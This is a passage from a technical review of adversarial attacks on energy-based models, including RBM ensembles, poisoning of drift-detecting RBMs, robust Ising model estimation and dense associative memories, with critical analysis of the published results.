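where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood and $\mathcal{A}$ is the average score that a critic gives the model's samples. The critic compares a sample's hidden activations with stored activations from real and generated data. In its simplest form it finds the five nearest and returns $2j/5 - 1$, where $j$ is the number that came from real data. Training then lowers the energy of samples that score above average and raises the energy of those that score below it.

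Fisher and colleagues tested BEAMs on clusters of points, MNIST digits and celebrity faces, and judged them by the samples they generated. Of five models, only the BEAM learned all three arrangements of clusters, the hardest of which was a 5-by-5 grid. They did not test the models on attacked inputs. Removing false regions of low energy could in principle help a detector reject strange images, but the critic acts only where the model's samples fall, and an attacked digit may lie elsewhere.

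*Adversarial Training Methods for Boltzmann Machines*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses "adversarial" in the GAN sense, though the title could suggest training on attacked inputs. De Rosa and colleagues describe its Adversarial RBM as a machine that generates colour images and learns by minimising an adversarial loss between the data's distribution and its own. They mention no test on attacked inputs. *Deep Adversarial Belief Networks* (2019) also uses the word this way, for training deep belief networks with measures other than likelihood.

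### From trained machines to generated ones

The pipeline of de Rosa and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train $K$ RBMs on 48,000 MNIST digits, with $K$ between 32 and 512. Each has 32, 64 or 128 hidden units and trains for ten passes through the data, using contrastive divergence with one sampling step.
2. Train a GAN on the $K$ weight matrices, each of which counts as one training example.
3. After every pass of GAN training, generate one matrix and put it into a randomly chosen original RBM with its biases reset. Measure the reconstruction error on 12,000 held-out digits, and after 4,000 passes keep the generator with the lowest error.
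4. Sample new matrices from that generator and build an RBM from each.
5. To classify a digit, pass each RBM's hidden activations to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. The label with the most votes wins.

Step 2 is a hard learning problem. With 128 hidden units, each matrix has 100,352 entries, and the GAN trains on at most 512 matrices. If the generator's last layer of 512 units connects to every entry, that layer has about 51 million weights, four times as many as 128 of the RBMs combined. The GAN could memorise some of its training examples.

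The order of the hidden units makes the GAN's task harder. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights and biases leaves an RBM's probabilities unchanged, so machines trained from different random starts may store the same stroke detector in different columns. A GAN that treats each position in the matrix as meaningful can then blend unrelated detectors. Adding machines to the GAN's training set would add more conflicting orders, which may be one reason the method got worse at large $K$.

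Step 3 depends partly on luck because each generator is scored on a single matrix. The lowest of 4,000 scores could belong to a generator that happened to produce one good matrix but usually produces worse ones.

### Results on unaltered digits

For machines with 128 hidden units, the results on the MNIST test set were:

| $K$ | Error, original | Error, generated | Accuracy, one original | Accuracy, one generated | Vote of originals | Vote of generated | Vote of half and half |
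|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 95.39% | 95.21% | 96.20% | 95.25% | 95.47% |
| 64 | 64.7 | 76.7 | 95.37% | 95.26% | 96.24% | 95.33% | 95.61% |
| 128 | 64.8 | 71.6 | 95.37% | 95.42% | 96.23% | 95.54% | 95.82% |
| 256 | 64.8 | 95.4 | 95.37% | 94.34% | 96.27% | 94.79% | 95.85% |
| 512 | 64.7 | 106.9 | 95.37% | 93.84% | 96.26% | 94.35% | 95.49% |

The original machines reconstructed digits better in all 15 combinations of $K$ and hidden-layer size. (The text at one point gives 64.756 as the generated machines' error at $K = 128$, but the results table lists that figure for the originals.) The errors are probably squared differences summed over the 784 pixels. If so, an all-black image would have an error of about 88, and the average machine generated at $K = 512$ did worse than that. Sampling each reconstructed pixel as 0 or 1 could explain part of this, since it inflates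 the error, but it would inflate the originals' errors too.

Classification suffered less than reconstruction. At $K = 128$ the generated machines averaged 95.42% accuracy and the originals 95.37%, a difference of five digits in 10,000. This was one of only three combinations out of 15 in which the generated machines were more accurate, so it supports only a claim of rough equality in a favourable setting. The SVM may explain why classification held up better, because it learns from whatever features an RBM produces and can compensate for some distortion in them.

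Voting helped the generated machines much less than the originals. At $K = 128$, it removed 19% of the originals' errors but under 3% of the generated machines' errors. With 32 hidden units and $K = 32$, voting raised accuracy from 90.94% to 94.44% for the originals, but only from 91.68% to 91.98% for the generated machines. A vote corrects a mistake only if enough members classify that digit correctly, so the generated machines must have made largely the same mistakes. The GAN had probably learned to produce variations on a few machines.

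Mixing generated machines with originals lowered accuracy. An ensemble of 64 originals scored 96.24%, while one of 64 originals and 64 generated machines scored 95.82%. An ensemble of 128 originals scored 96.23%, while one of 128 originals and 640 generated machines scored 95.62%. Hundreds of similar votes from generated machines can outweigh the fewer, more varied votes from originals.

De Rosa and colleagues' table suggests that vast numbers of RBMs are unnecessary, since going from 32 originals to 512 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. That weakens the case for their method, which they present as a way to avoid training so many. Training the GAN also requires $K$ trained RBMs, so the method saves work only for someone who wants many more than $K$. Their formula for the method's computation includes training the RBMs, training and validating the GAN, and sampling. It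 omits the SVMs, although each new RBM has its own features and so presumably needs its own SVM. Fitting an SVM to tens of thousands of digits could well take longer than training a small RBM for ten passes.

### What similar machines mean for robustness

If the generated machines do share their mistakes on clean digits, they may share their weaknesses under attack too. Suppose an ensemble averages the margins of $N$ machines, where a margin is the score for the correct label minus the score for a rival. Let every machine's margin have a gradient of length $g$, and let $c$ be the average cosine of the angle between two machines' gradients. The length of the ensemble's gradient is then

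$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}.$$

With 128 machines and unrelated gradients ($c = 0$), this is $0.09g$, so a small attack would move the average margin far less than a single machine's margin. At $c = 0.3$ it is $0.55g$, and adding machines cannot bring it below $\sqrt{c}\,g$. At $c = 0.95$ it is $0.97g$, so the ensemble would be nearly as easy to attack as one machine. Even the original RBMs probably have somewhat similar gradients because they were trained on the same digits, and the GAN would push $c$ higher.

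The mixture of 128 original and 640 generated machines could be especially vulnerable to attack. The generated machines make up 83% of the votes, so an attacker could ignore the originals. If the generated machines are close to copies of one another, an image that fools one might fool most of the rest.

Results from other ensembles also give little reason to assume that voting protects against manipulated inputs. Liang and Samavi (2020), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, combine one mechanism that increases robustness but lowers accuracy with another that improves accuracy but does not always increase robustness. The gain in clean accuracy that de Rosa and colleagues measured from voting could easily come without a gain in robustness. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attackers needed only slightly more distortion to bypass an ensemble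 of detectors than to bypass its strongest member, and that examples made for one defence often worked on others. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports that an ensemble built from image transformations was less robust to adaptive attacks than expected.

These results concern other kinds of ensemble, and ensembles of RBMs might do better. Kehoe and colleagues measured attacks on single RBMs but not on groups of RBMs that vote, so the question is open.

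### An experiment that would test the claim

A test should compare a single original RBM, a vote of 32 original RBMs, a vote of 32 generated ones, and a half-and-half mixture of the two kinds. It should also include one large RBM with 4,096 hidden units, as many as 32 small machines have together, because a vote might seem robust only because it has more features.

"Slightly or profoundly modified" data should include random noise and covered blocks at several levels, as well as attacks. For damaged digits, the reconstruction error has to be the distance from the reconstruction to the clean digit, because otherwise a machine that just copied its input would score well for preserving the damage.

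The attack should start with the gradient of one member. An SVM with the radial kernel that de Rosa and colleagues used computes scores of the form

$$s(p) = \beta + \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\kappa \lVert p - p_i\rVert^2},$$

where $p$ holds the hidden probabilities for the image, the $p_i$ are those of selected training digits, and $\alpha_i$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are constants. With $W$ and $D_h$ as in the toy machine's reconstruction, the gradient for the pixels is $W D_h \nabla_p s$. This is easy to compute if the machine passes on probabilities. If it passes on sampled zeros and ones, the attacker needs the averaging and smooth substitutes described earlier.

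The majority vote needs separate treatment, because the number of votes for a label does not change until some machine switches sides, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, an extreme case of gradient masking. The attacker should instead take many small steps that raise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} L\big(s_k(x'),\, y\big),$$

where $s_k$ stands for machine $k$'s label scores, and check the actual vote after each step. A second version should concentrate on the machines closest to switching, because the attacker needs only enough votes for some wrong label to win. An image counts as robustly classified only if both versions fail. Attacking a single member and then testing the whole ensemble would be only a transferred attack.

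The results should give clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several budgets. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) reports roughly this for an ensemble trained to make its members differ. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this training raised accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ from 84.6% to 86.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 91.8%, compared with a baseline ensemble. Many-step attacks could change the comparison.

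Measuring how often attacks transfer between machines would show whether generated RBMs have any value as a defence. The tester makes attacked digits for each machine and records how often each of the others misclassifies them. If attacks transfer much more often between generated machines than between originals, sampling more machines from the GAN adds very little protection.

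## Poisoned data streams and a restricted Boltzmann machine built to detect drift

RBM training is exposed to poisoning because each contrastive divergence update depends on the average of $v_i h_j$ over the training data. Let $m$ be the average on clean examples and $q$ the average on the attacker's false ones. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples is false, the data average at the current weights becomes

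$$(1-\epsilon)\,m + \epsilon\, q.$$

Both $m$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, so the average shifts by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose two pixels are on together in 10% of clean images, and an attacker replaces 5% of the images with ones in which both are on. The rate rises to $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145$.

A small shift in an average can still cause a large change in energy. Suppose each of the two pixels was on in 31.6% of clean images, independently of the other. To match the poisoned images, a model of these two pixels must lower the energy of "both on" by 0.42, compared with a model that treats them as independent. If each pixel was on in only 1% of clean images, the same attack raises the joint rate from 0.0001 to 0.05, and the energy must fall by 6.3. An attacker therefore gains most from combinations that are rare in clean data, such as two lit corners of a digit image.

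Poisoned training data can also defeat a detector that rejects inputs with high free energy. If the poisoned 5% of the training data consists of copies of a single image, a model that fits the data perfectly gives that image a probability of at least 5%, probably far more than any genuine image. Higher probability means lower free energy, so the detector would accept the poisoned image.

### Real and false changes in a stream

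A system that keeps learning while in use gives an attacker repeated chances to poison it. Its data arrive as a stream, and their distribution may change for innocent reasons, such as a shift in shoppers' tastes or a broken sensor. This is called concept drift. A drift detector monitors the stream and signals when the classifier should adapt. Typically, the system starts storing recent examples after a first warning and, after a second signal, replaces the old classifier with one trained on those examples. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm so that the new classifier is trained on poisoned data, or hide a real change so that an outdated classifier stays in use.

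In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) propose an RBM as the drift detector and divide attacks into two types. In an instance-based attack, the attacker adds individual examples with wrong labels or altered features. These should not cause a false alarm, but they can slow or distort the classifier's adaptation to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent group that looks like a new kind of data. An outlier filter will miss them because they resemble one another, and they can cause a false alarm or cancel the adaptation.

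A coherent group of poisoned examples may look exactly like real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poisoned examples make up a small part of the stream and may come in bursts, while real drift becomes more visible over time. An attacker could violate this assumption by slowly increasing the amount of poison.

### How the detector raises an alarm

The detector is an RBM with label units $z_k$. Its basic energy $E$ is the standard RBM energy plus two terms for the labels, $-\sum_k c_k z_k - \sum_{j,k} u_{jk} h_j z_k$. It processes the stream in batches of 25 to 100 examples. For an example with features $x_i$ and label $y$, it samples the hidden layer, reconstructs the features as $\tilde x_i$ and the label probabilities as $\tilde y_k$, and computes the error

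$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde x_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde y_k)^2},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. A wrong label can affect this error strongly. In a two-class problem, if the machine gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the label adds 0.02 to the sum under the root. If an attacker has flipped the label and the reconstruction stays the same, it adds 1.62.

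The detector averages $R$ over each batch and fits a straight line to the averages in a sliding window. With $R_t$ for the average in batch $t$ and $n$ batches in the window, the slope is

$$Q = \frac{n\sum t R_t - \sum t \sum R_t}{n \sum t^2 - \left(\sum t\right)^2}.$$

For four batches with errors of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, the slope is 0.12 per batch. The detector then applies a Granger causality test to the trends from successive batches to check whether the earlier trend helps to forecast the later one. If it doesn't, the detector raises an alarm.

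This rule could raise false alarms on a stable stream. If the error only fluctuates at random around a constant level, its past values may barely help forecast later ones, even though the stream has not changed. Overlapping windows would make successive slopes similar and reduce this problem. Korycki and Krawczyk report the accuracy of the classifier that the detector controls, but not how often the detector raises false alarms on clean data.

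### The robust gradient and the robust energy

The basic detector learns from the same stream that it monitors, so poison can change its own weights. The first protection multiplies the data term of the weight update by a factor $\hat\theta_i$:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} - \eta\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}} - \hat\theta_i \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}}\right),$$

$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{a=1}^n \rho\!\left(\frac{L_i(y_a;z)-\theta}{s_i}\right), \qquad s_i = \hat\sigma_i\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log(2/\delta)}}.$$

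Here $n$ is the number of examples in the batch, $L_i$ is a loss comparing the true and predicted labels, $\hat\sigma_i$ measures the spread of the losses, and $\delta$ is a confidence setting. With $\rho(u)=u^2$, $\hat\theta_i$ is the ordinary mean of the losses. A $\rho$ that grows more slowly than $u^2$ gives extreme losses less influence.

As written, this factor seems to work against the defence. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest a loss of 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, which makes $\hat\theta_i$ roughly the batch's error rate. The data term then almost vanishes when the labels match the predictions and gets more weight when an attacker has flipped some labels. The factor also scales the average for the whole batch, so it cannot remove individual false examples.

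Applying the robust average to each example's value of $v_i h_j$ would make more sense, but even this has limits when the values are 0 and 1. In the example above, two pixels are on together in 14.5% of images. About a third of those cases are false, but this can't be detected from the rate alone, so a defence has to examine many pairs at once.

The second protection changes the energy to

$$E_R = E + \tfrac12\sum_i g_i (v_i-\tilde v_i)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(\tilde v_i-\tilde b_i)^2}{\tilde\sigma_i^2}.$$

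The gates $g_i$, noisy values $\tilde v_i$ and Gaussian noise term work as they do in the Robust Boltzmann Machine for faces, but this version has no biases favouring an open gate, no adjustable penalty and no second RBM to model the shape of the damage.

With those omissions, the energy gives an open gate a probability of $\sigma(-\tfrac12(v_i-\tilde v_i)^2)$. If both values lie between 0 and 1, this probability is 0.50 for a perfect match and 0.38 for the worst possible mismatch. Unlike the gate in the face model, this gate therefore barely distinguishes sound features from corrupted ones. The label units have no gates, so a flipped label cannot close a gate directly.

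### Tests on twelve streams

Korycki and Krawczyk used six artificial streams and six real ones, with 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. The real streams covered protein structure, particle physics (two streams), building sensors, attacks by networks of hijacked devices, and computer intrusions. Every detector controlled the same kind of classifier, a decision tree that updates as data arrive. For the instance-based attack, Korycki and Krawczyk randomly chose 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the examples and switched their labels to another class at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial groups of 250 examples.

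The five rival detectors are statistical tests that mostly track the classifier's mistakes, for example by the distance between errors or a moving average. To compare them, Korycki and Krawczyk define the Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). If $M_0$ is the accuracy on the clean stream and $M_l$ the accuracy at attack level $l$, then

$$\text{RLR}_l = \frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0}, \qquad \text{RLR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \omega_l\,\text{RLR}_l,$$

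where $K$ is the number of levels and the weights $\omega_l$ add up to 1. The scores, averaged here over the twelve streams, were:

| Detector | Changed labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust RBM | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Wilcoxon rank sum test (WSTD) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Reactive drift detection (RDDM) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Fast Hoeffding drift detection (FHDDM) | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Moving average of errors (ECDD) | 0.59 | 0.40 |
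| Early drift detection (EDDM) | 0.57 | 0.39 |

These scores cannot come from the printed formula. In the formula, a higher RLR means a greater loss, yet Korycki and Krawczyk treat the highest score as the best. They also weight all five levels equally, so each $\omega_l$ is 0.2, and the formula then divides by $K$, which caps the result at 0.2. The scores may be the average share of its clean accuracy that the classifier keeps under attack. If so, the classifier with the robust RBM kept 82% of its accuracy under changed labels and 75% under false concepts.

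Even that reading doesn't easily explain the protein stream results. The largest concept-based attack added 25,000 false examples to 9.6 million, or about 0.26%, yet the five competing methods scored between 0.17 and 0.26. To score that low, the classifier would have had to misclassify most examples in a two-class problem even though more than 99% of its data was genuine. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that the poisoned examples took over the updating process. A false alarm could do temporary damage, but it's hard to see why an adaptive tree would not recover. The robust RBM had the best score on every stream under both attacks, so the ranking is consistent, but the size of its advantage is doubtful.

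The restricted Boltzmann machine also had the best scores when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. In those tests, it averaged 0.74 under changed labels and 0.66 under false concepts, compared with 0.56 and 0.34 for the best rival.

Another experiment removed the two protections in turn. These scores combine fully and sparsely labelled streams, again averaged over all twelve:

| Version | Changed labels | False concepts |
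|---|---|---|
| Basic RBM | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Robust energy only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The basic RBM performed about as well as the better rivals, so the advantage comes from the protections. The gradient protection helped more against changed labels, while the energy protection helped more against false concepts. Such large gains are hard to reconcile with the formulas above, so the program may have differed from its description. Korycki and Krawczyk (2024) published a two-page *Correction* after the paper appeared in a journal, so the preprint's formulas and scores may not be final.

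The instance-based attack was also weaker than the threat it represents. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish random noise from poison designed to do damage, but this attack changed randomly chosen labels at random, which is noise. They did not test an adaptive attack on the detector. An obvious one would introduce false examples slowly enough for the RBM to learn them, so that the reconstruction error never rises sharply.

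### What theory guarantees for Ising models

Stronger claims are possible for Ising models, the family to which Boltzmann machines belong. An Ising model has units $x_i$ that are +1 or -1, with

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}x_i x_j + \sum_i \theta_i x_i\Big).$$

The $\theta_{ij}$ are the links between units, and the $\theta_i$, called the external field, act as biases. In Huber's contamination model, each training example comes from the true distribution with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from any distribution the attacker chooses with probability $\epsilon$.

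Some error is then unavoidable even with unlimited data, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out for Huber's model in general. For example, if two units have a link $\theta$ and no external field, the average of $x_1x_2$ is $\tanh\theta$. An attacker who controls a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data can bring this average to zero by adding pairs with opposite signs if $\tanh\theta = \epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. With 5% of the data poisoned, this completely hides a link of 0.053.

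Prasad, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learning Ising Models under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the damage need not be much worse than this. They assume no external field and weak links, with the absolute links of every unit adding up to at most $1-\alpha$ for some $\alpha>0$. With enough data, their estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, for every unit $i$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta(i)-\theta(i)\rVert_2 \lesssim \epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)},$$

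where $\theta(i)$ lists the links of unit $i$ and $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on $\alpha$. The error does not grow with the number of units. If the weakest true link is large enough compared with the contamination, one can also recover exactly which units are linked.

The estimator compares the model's probabilities with the data's frequencies on a carefully chosen collection of sets and picks the model with the smallest worst mismatch. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it in practice. They also propose predicting each unit from the others and trimming outlying gradients in every direction, but the number of directions grows exponentially.

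Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition*, found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Their attacker is stronger, able to remove probability from genuine examples as well as add false ones. Their condition on the links is the same (the Dobrushin condition in the title), and with no external field the algorithm guarantees

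$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_F \le C\,\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon),$$

where the norm covers all links together and $C$ depends on how far the links stay below the limit. The learned distribution is equally close to the true one in total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. No method can get below an error proportional to $\epsilon$, so this is optimal up to the logarithm.

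The algorithm estimates the averages of all products $x_i x_j$ together, which exposes poison that would be undetectable in any single average. An attacker who shifts many averages in the same direction has to use examples whose corresponding products add up to unusual sums. Identifying unusual sums requires an estimate of how much they normally vary, which depends on the unknown links. The algorithm therefore starts with a rough estimate of the links, computes the expected variation, re-estimates the averages and repeats.

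The weak-link condition ensures that the products vary enough for a small error in the averages to cause only a small error in the links. Without enough variation, as with the earlier pixels that were almost always off, a small error in the averages can cause a large error in the links. For models with small external fields and sufficiently weak links, Diakonikolas and colleagues still guarantee that the learned distribution is close to the true one, but not that the links are accurate.

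None of these guarantees covers an RBM with hidden units, because both papers assume that the learner observes every unit. Summing out the hidden units creates interactions among three or more pixels, so the visible layer alone is generally not an Ising model of this kind. The hidden averages used in training also depend on the current weights, which the poison may already have changed. Even if the hidden units were observed, typical weights would break the condition. A weight $w$ between 0/1 units corresponds to a link of $w/4$ between ±1 units, so a hidden unit with 784 weights of average size 0.05 has links that add up to 9.8, and the limit is below 1. The algorithm also needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ examples for $d$ units, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 784 pixels and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is roughly 250 million examples, compared with the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

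Random corruption is easier to handle. *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) cites a result by Goel, Kane and Klivans that a suitable denoising procedure can still recover the model's parameters. *Robust Estimation for Dependent Binary Network Data* (2025) develops an estimator for a single Ising parameter from one sample that may be contaminated, and notes that there are still relatively few robust methods for such models.

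### Checking the data against a trusted sample

Defences developed for classifiers might also help RBMs. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several, including removing examples that lower accuracy, discarding outliers and using a small trusted dataset. In the two-pixel example, the clean rate of 0.10 could be estimated from 4,000 trusted images with a standard error of about 0.005. A rate of 0.145 in the training data would then be over nine standard errors too high, which would stand out even among the 307,000 pairs of pixels in an MNIST image. An attacker could respond by spreading smaller shifts over many pairs.

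In a changing stream, trusted data also go out of date. Comparing new data with last month's trusted examples can show that the stream has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change is genuine, for instance by checking a few new examples at their source.

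## Networks that settle into an energy minimum: dense associative memory and equilibrium propagation

An energy-based model can also serve as a memory. The network starts from an input and updates its units to lower the energy until it reaches a minimum, where a stored pattern lies. All the starting points that lead to a minimum form its basin of attraction. A slightly altered input usually lies in the same basin as the original, so the network should end at the same pattern. Several claims that such networks resist attacks without special training rest on this attractor argument.

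The argument holds for changes that stay inside the basin, but we can't infer from it how far away the edge is. The toy RBM also settled, even though its clean image was very close to the tipping point.

How the network receives its input also matters. Take a single unit with the update

$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + x,$$

where $x$ is the input and $a = 0.9$. If an attacker changes only the starting value $s_0$ by $\delta$, the difference after 70 updates is $0.9^{70}\delta$, or about $0.0006\,\delta$. If the attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$, the change acts at every update and the difference grows to

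$$\frac{1-a^{70}}{1-a}\,\delta \approx 10\,\delta.$$

Settling therefore erases a change to the starting point but can amplify a change to an input that stays fixed. The attractor argument applies to a classical Hopfield memory because the damaged image is the starting point. It does not apply directly to the classifiers discussed below, which hold the image fixed while other units settle or update.

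### Dense associative memory

A dense associative memory stores patterns $\xi^\mu$ and gives a state $v$ the energy

$$E(v) = -\sum_\mu F_n\Big(\sum_i \xi^\mu_i v_i\Big), \qquad F_n(u) = \begin{cases} u^n & u \ge 0\\ 0 & u<0.\end{cases}$$

The inner sum is the overlap between the state and a memory, and $n$ is the interaction power. Setting $n=2$ gives the classical Hopfield network, except for the cut-off at zero. Genovese's energy for RBMs with heavy-tailed hidden units has nearly the same form.

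Raising $n$ reduces the number of memories that influence the result. Suppose one memory has 90% of the greatest possible overlap with an image and ten others have 50% each. At $n=2$ the ten together contribute three times as much as the one, but at $n=20$ the one contributes about 13,000 times as much as the ten together. A network trained with small $n$ therefore learns features, such as strokes, that many digits share and that influence the result only in combination. With large $n$, most memories become prototypes that each resemble a whole digit.

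Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained four such networks on MNIST, with $n$ = 2, 3, 20 and 30. Each had 2,000 memories, 784 pixel units with values from -1 to 1, and ten label units. To classify a digit, the network holds the pixels fixed, starts every label unit at "off", and updates each one once. Write $h_\mu$ for the overlap of the pixels with memory $\mu$, and $r_{\mu\alpha}$ for the sum of that memory's weights to all labels other than $\alpha$. The output for label $\alpha$ is

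$$Y_\alpha = \tanh\Big[\beta\sum_\mu \big(F_n(h_\mu + \xi^\mu_\alpha - r_{\mu\alpha}) - F_n(h_\mu - \xi^\mu_\alpha - r_{\mu\alpha})\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the steepness. The bracket compares the energy with the label off and on, and the label with the largest output wins.

Krotov and Hopfield's earlier paper, *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), explains that the network could update every unit many times, but that digit classification uses at most one update step and keeps the image fixed. It also shows that the classifier is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer whose activation function has power $n-1$. At $n=2$ this is the rectified linear unit. Any robustness at high $n$ must therefore come from the shape of the activation function rather than from settling into an energy minimum.

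### Speckles, ghosts and transferred attacks

The four networks had similar error rates on clean digits, between 1.44% and 1.80%, which makes their failures easier to compare. In one test, Krotov and Hopfield started from random noise and followed the gradient towards each label. The result was a speckled image that the network classified with confidence when $n$ = 2 or 3, and a recognisable digit when $n$ = 20 or 30.

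In another test, they started from an image of a real digit and changed it along the gradient towards the network's second-ranked label until the top two labels tied. At low $n$, the image at the tie looked like the original with a little speckle. At $n=30$, it looked like two digits blended together, or like the original with a faint trace of the other digit.

The energy function explains why the ghosts appear at high $n$. The derivative of $F_n(h_\mu)$ with respect to pixel $i$ is $n h_\mu^{n-1}\xi^\mu_i$, so at high $n$ the gradient comes almost entirely from the closest prototypes, and the attack adds the nearest prototype of the target digit and subtracts that of the true one. At low $n$ the gradient mixes hundreds of features and looks like noise.

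Krotov and Hopfield then attacked all 10,000 test digits with each network, stopping one step past the decision boundary, and gave the results to all four. The error rates were:

| Images made against | Tested on $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=20$ | $n=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=2$ | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| $n=3$ | 33.9% | 99.0% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| $n=20$ | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.8% |
| $n=30$ | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |

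Images made to fool the low-$n$ networks rarely fooled the $n=30$ network, raising its error only from 1.8% to about 3.4%. It therefore resists an attacker who has only an ordinary network and never adapts. But it misclassified 98.8% of the images made against it, so adversarial examples exist for it too. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) notes the same limitation.

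The attacked images were also about as weak as they could be, because each lay only one step past the boundary of the network it was made against. If the $n=30$ boundary lay 20% further in the same direction, none of these images would cross it, but slightly larger changes would succeed. Krotov and Hopfield did not test larger changes. They also did not train a second $n=30$ network and use it to attack the first, as an attacker who knew the design would. The 56.9% in the bottom row suggests that a high-$n$ substitute could be much more effective than a low-$n$ one.

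Krotov and Hopfield argue that attacks made with a high-$n$ network pose no security problem, because people would also see the second digit in the image. This depends on how strong the second digit has to be, and they show example pictures without reporting the size of the changes. Some arithmetic suggests that it could be faint. Suppose two prototypes differ in 100 pixels, each either −1 or 1, and the input is identical to one of them. The input's overlap with that prototype is 200 higher than its overlap with the other, and an attacker who moves each of those pixels by $\epsilon$ reduces this difference by $200\epsilon$. The label changes at $\epsilon = 1$, when all 100 pixels are visibly mid-grey. A real digit that fits its prototype less well might have a difference of only 40. The label then changes at $\epsilon = 0.2$, which is 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

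In this example $n$ drops out, because raising two overlaps to the same power doesn't change which is larger. Once a single prototype on each side decides the label, raising $n$ further should not move the boundary much. Robustness then depends on how close real digits are to their own prototypes. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Schott and colleagues attacked also compared images with whole examples, and it kept only 22% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3.

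Krotov and Hopfield also propose using a high-n network as a guard that discards any input it cannot classify with confidence. The $n=30$ network's average confidence was about 10% on the speckled images made with $n=2$, which means it had no preference among the ten labels. But its confidence was only 25% on the images made with $n=20$, which Krotov and Hopfield describe as clear digits. At $n=30$, a 10% drop in overlap cuts a memory's term in the energy to about 4% of its former size, so low confidence may mean only that an image is a little too far from every prototype. The guard could therefore reject many legitimate digits in unfamiliar handwriting.

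### Robustness as a function of the interaction power

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) derives a formula for how much tampering such a memory can withstand. The "teacher" is an ordinary Hopfield network with one hidden pattern of $N$ entries, each +1 or -1. It generates $M$ examples so noisy that none resembles the pattern. The "student" is a dense network of power $n$ that stores those examples as its memories. With enough examples, their weak correlations with the pattern add up and create an energy minimum at the pattern.

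The attacker starts the student at the correct pattern but replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of its entries with those of one example. The example attracts the state with a strength proportional to $\epsilon^{n-1}$. The pattern attracts it with a strength proportional to $\eta\alpha(1-\epsilon)^{n-1}$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{M\,(n/2+1)!}{N^{n/2}}$$

measures the number of examples, and $\eta$ depends on the teacher's noise and on $n$. Setting the two equal gives the largest attack from which the student still recovers:

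$$\epsilon^* = \frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{1+(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

The formula holds for large networks at zero temperature with an even $n$ of at least 4. For $n=4$ and $\eta\alpha=1$ it gives 0.5. About half of the replaced entries already agree with the example, so the attacker flips only about a quarter of the pattern. Simulations with 1,024 entries matched the formula well for a typical example and fairly well for the example closest to the pattern.

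Random replacements are far less harmful because they overlap with any one example by only about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so no example attracts the state strongly. With $N=1024$ and $n=4$, that attraction is about 4,000 times weaker than when the attacker copies half of an example. The attack works because it adds something the network has stored. Thériault and Tantari compare this to gradient attacks, which add features stored in the weights of ordinary networks.

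The formula does not confirm that a higher $n$ is safer. If $\eta\alpha$ stays fixed, raising $n$ moves the threshold towards one half, so a threshold above one half falls and one below it rises. Raising $n$ also increases the data needed to keep $\alpha$ at 1, which with 1,024 entries is about 175,000 examples for $n=4$ and 45 million for $n=6$. If the student had only 175,000 examples and $\eta$ stayed at 1, going from $n=4$ to $n=6$ would lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25.

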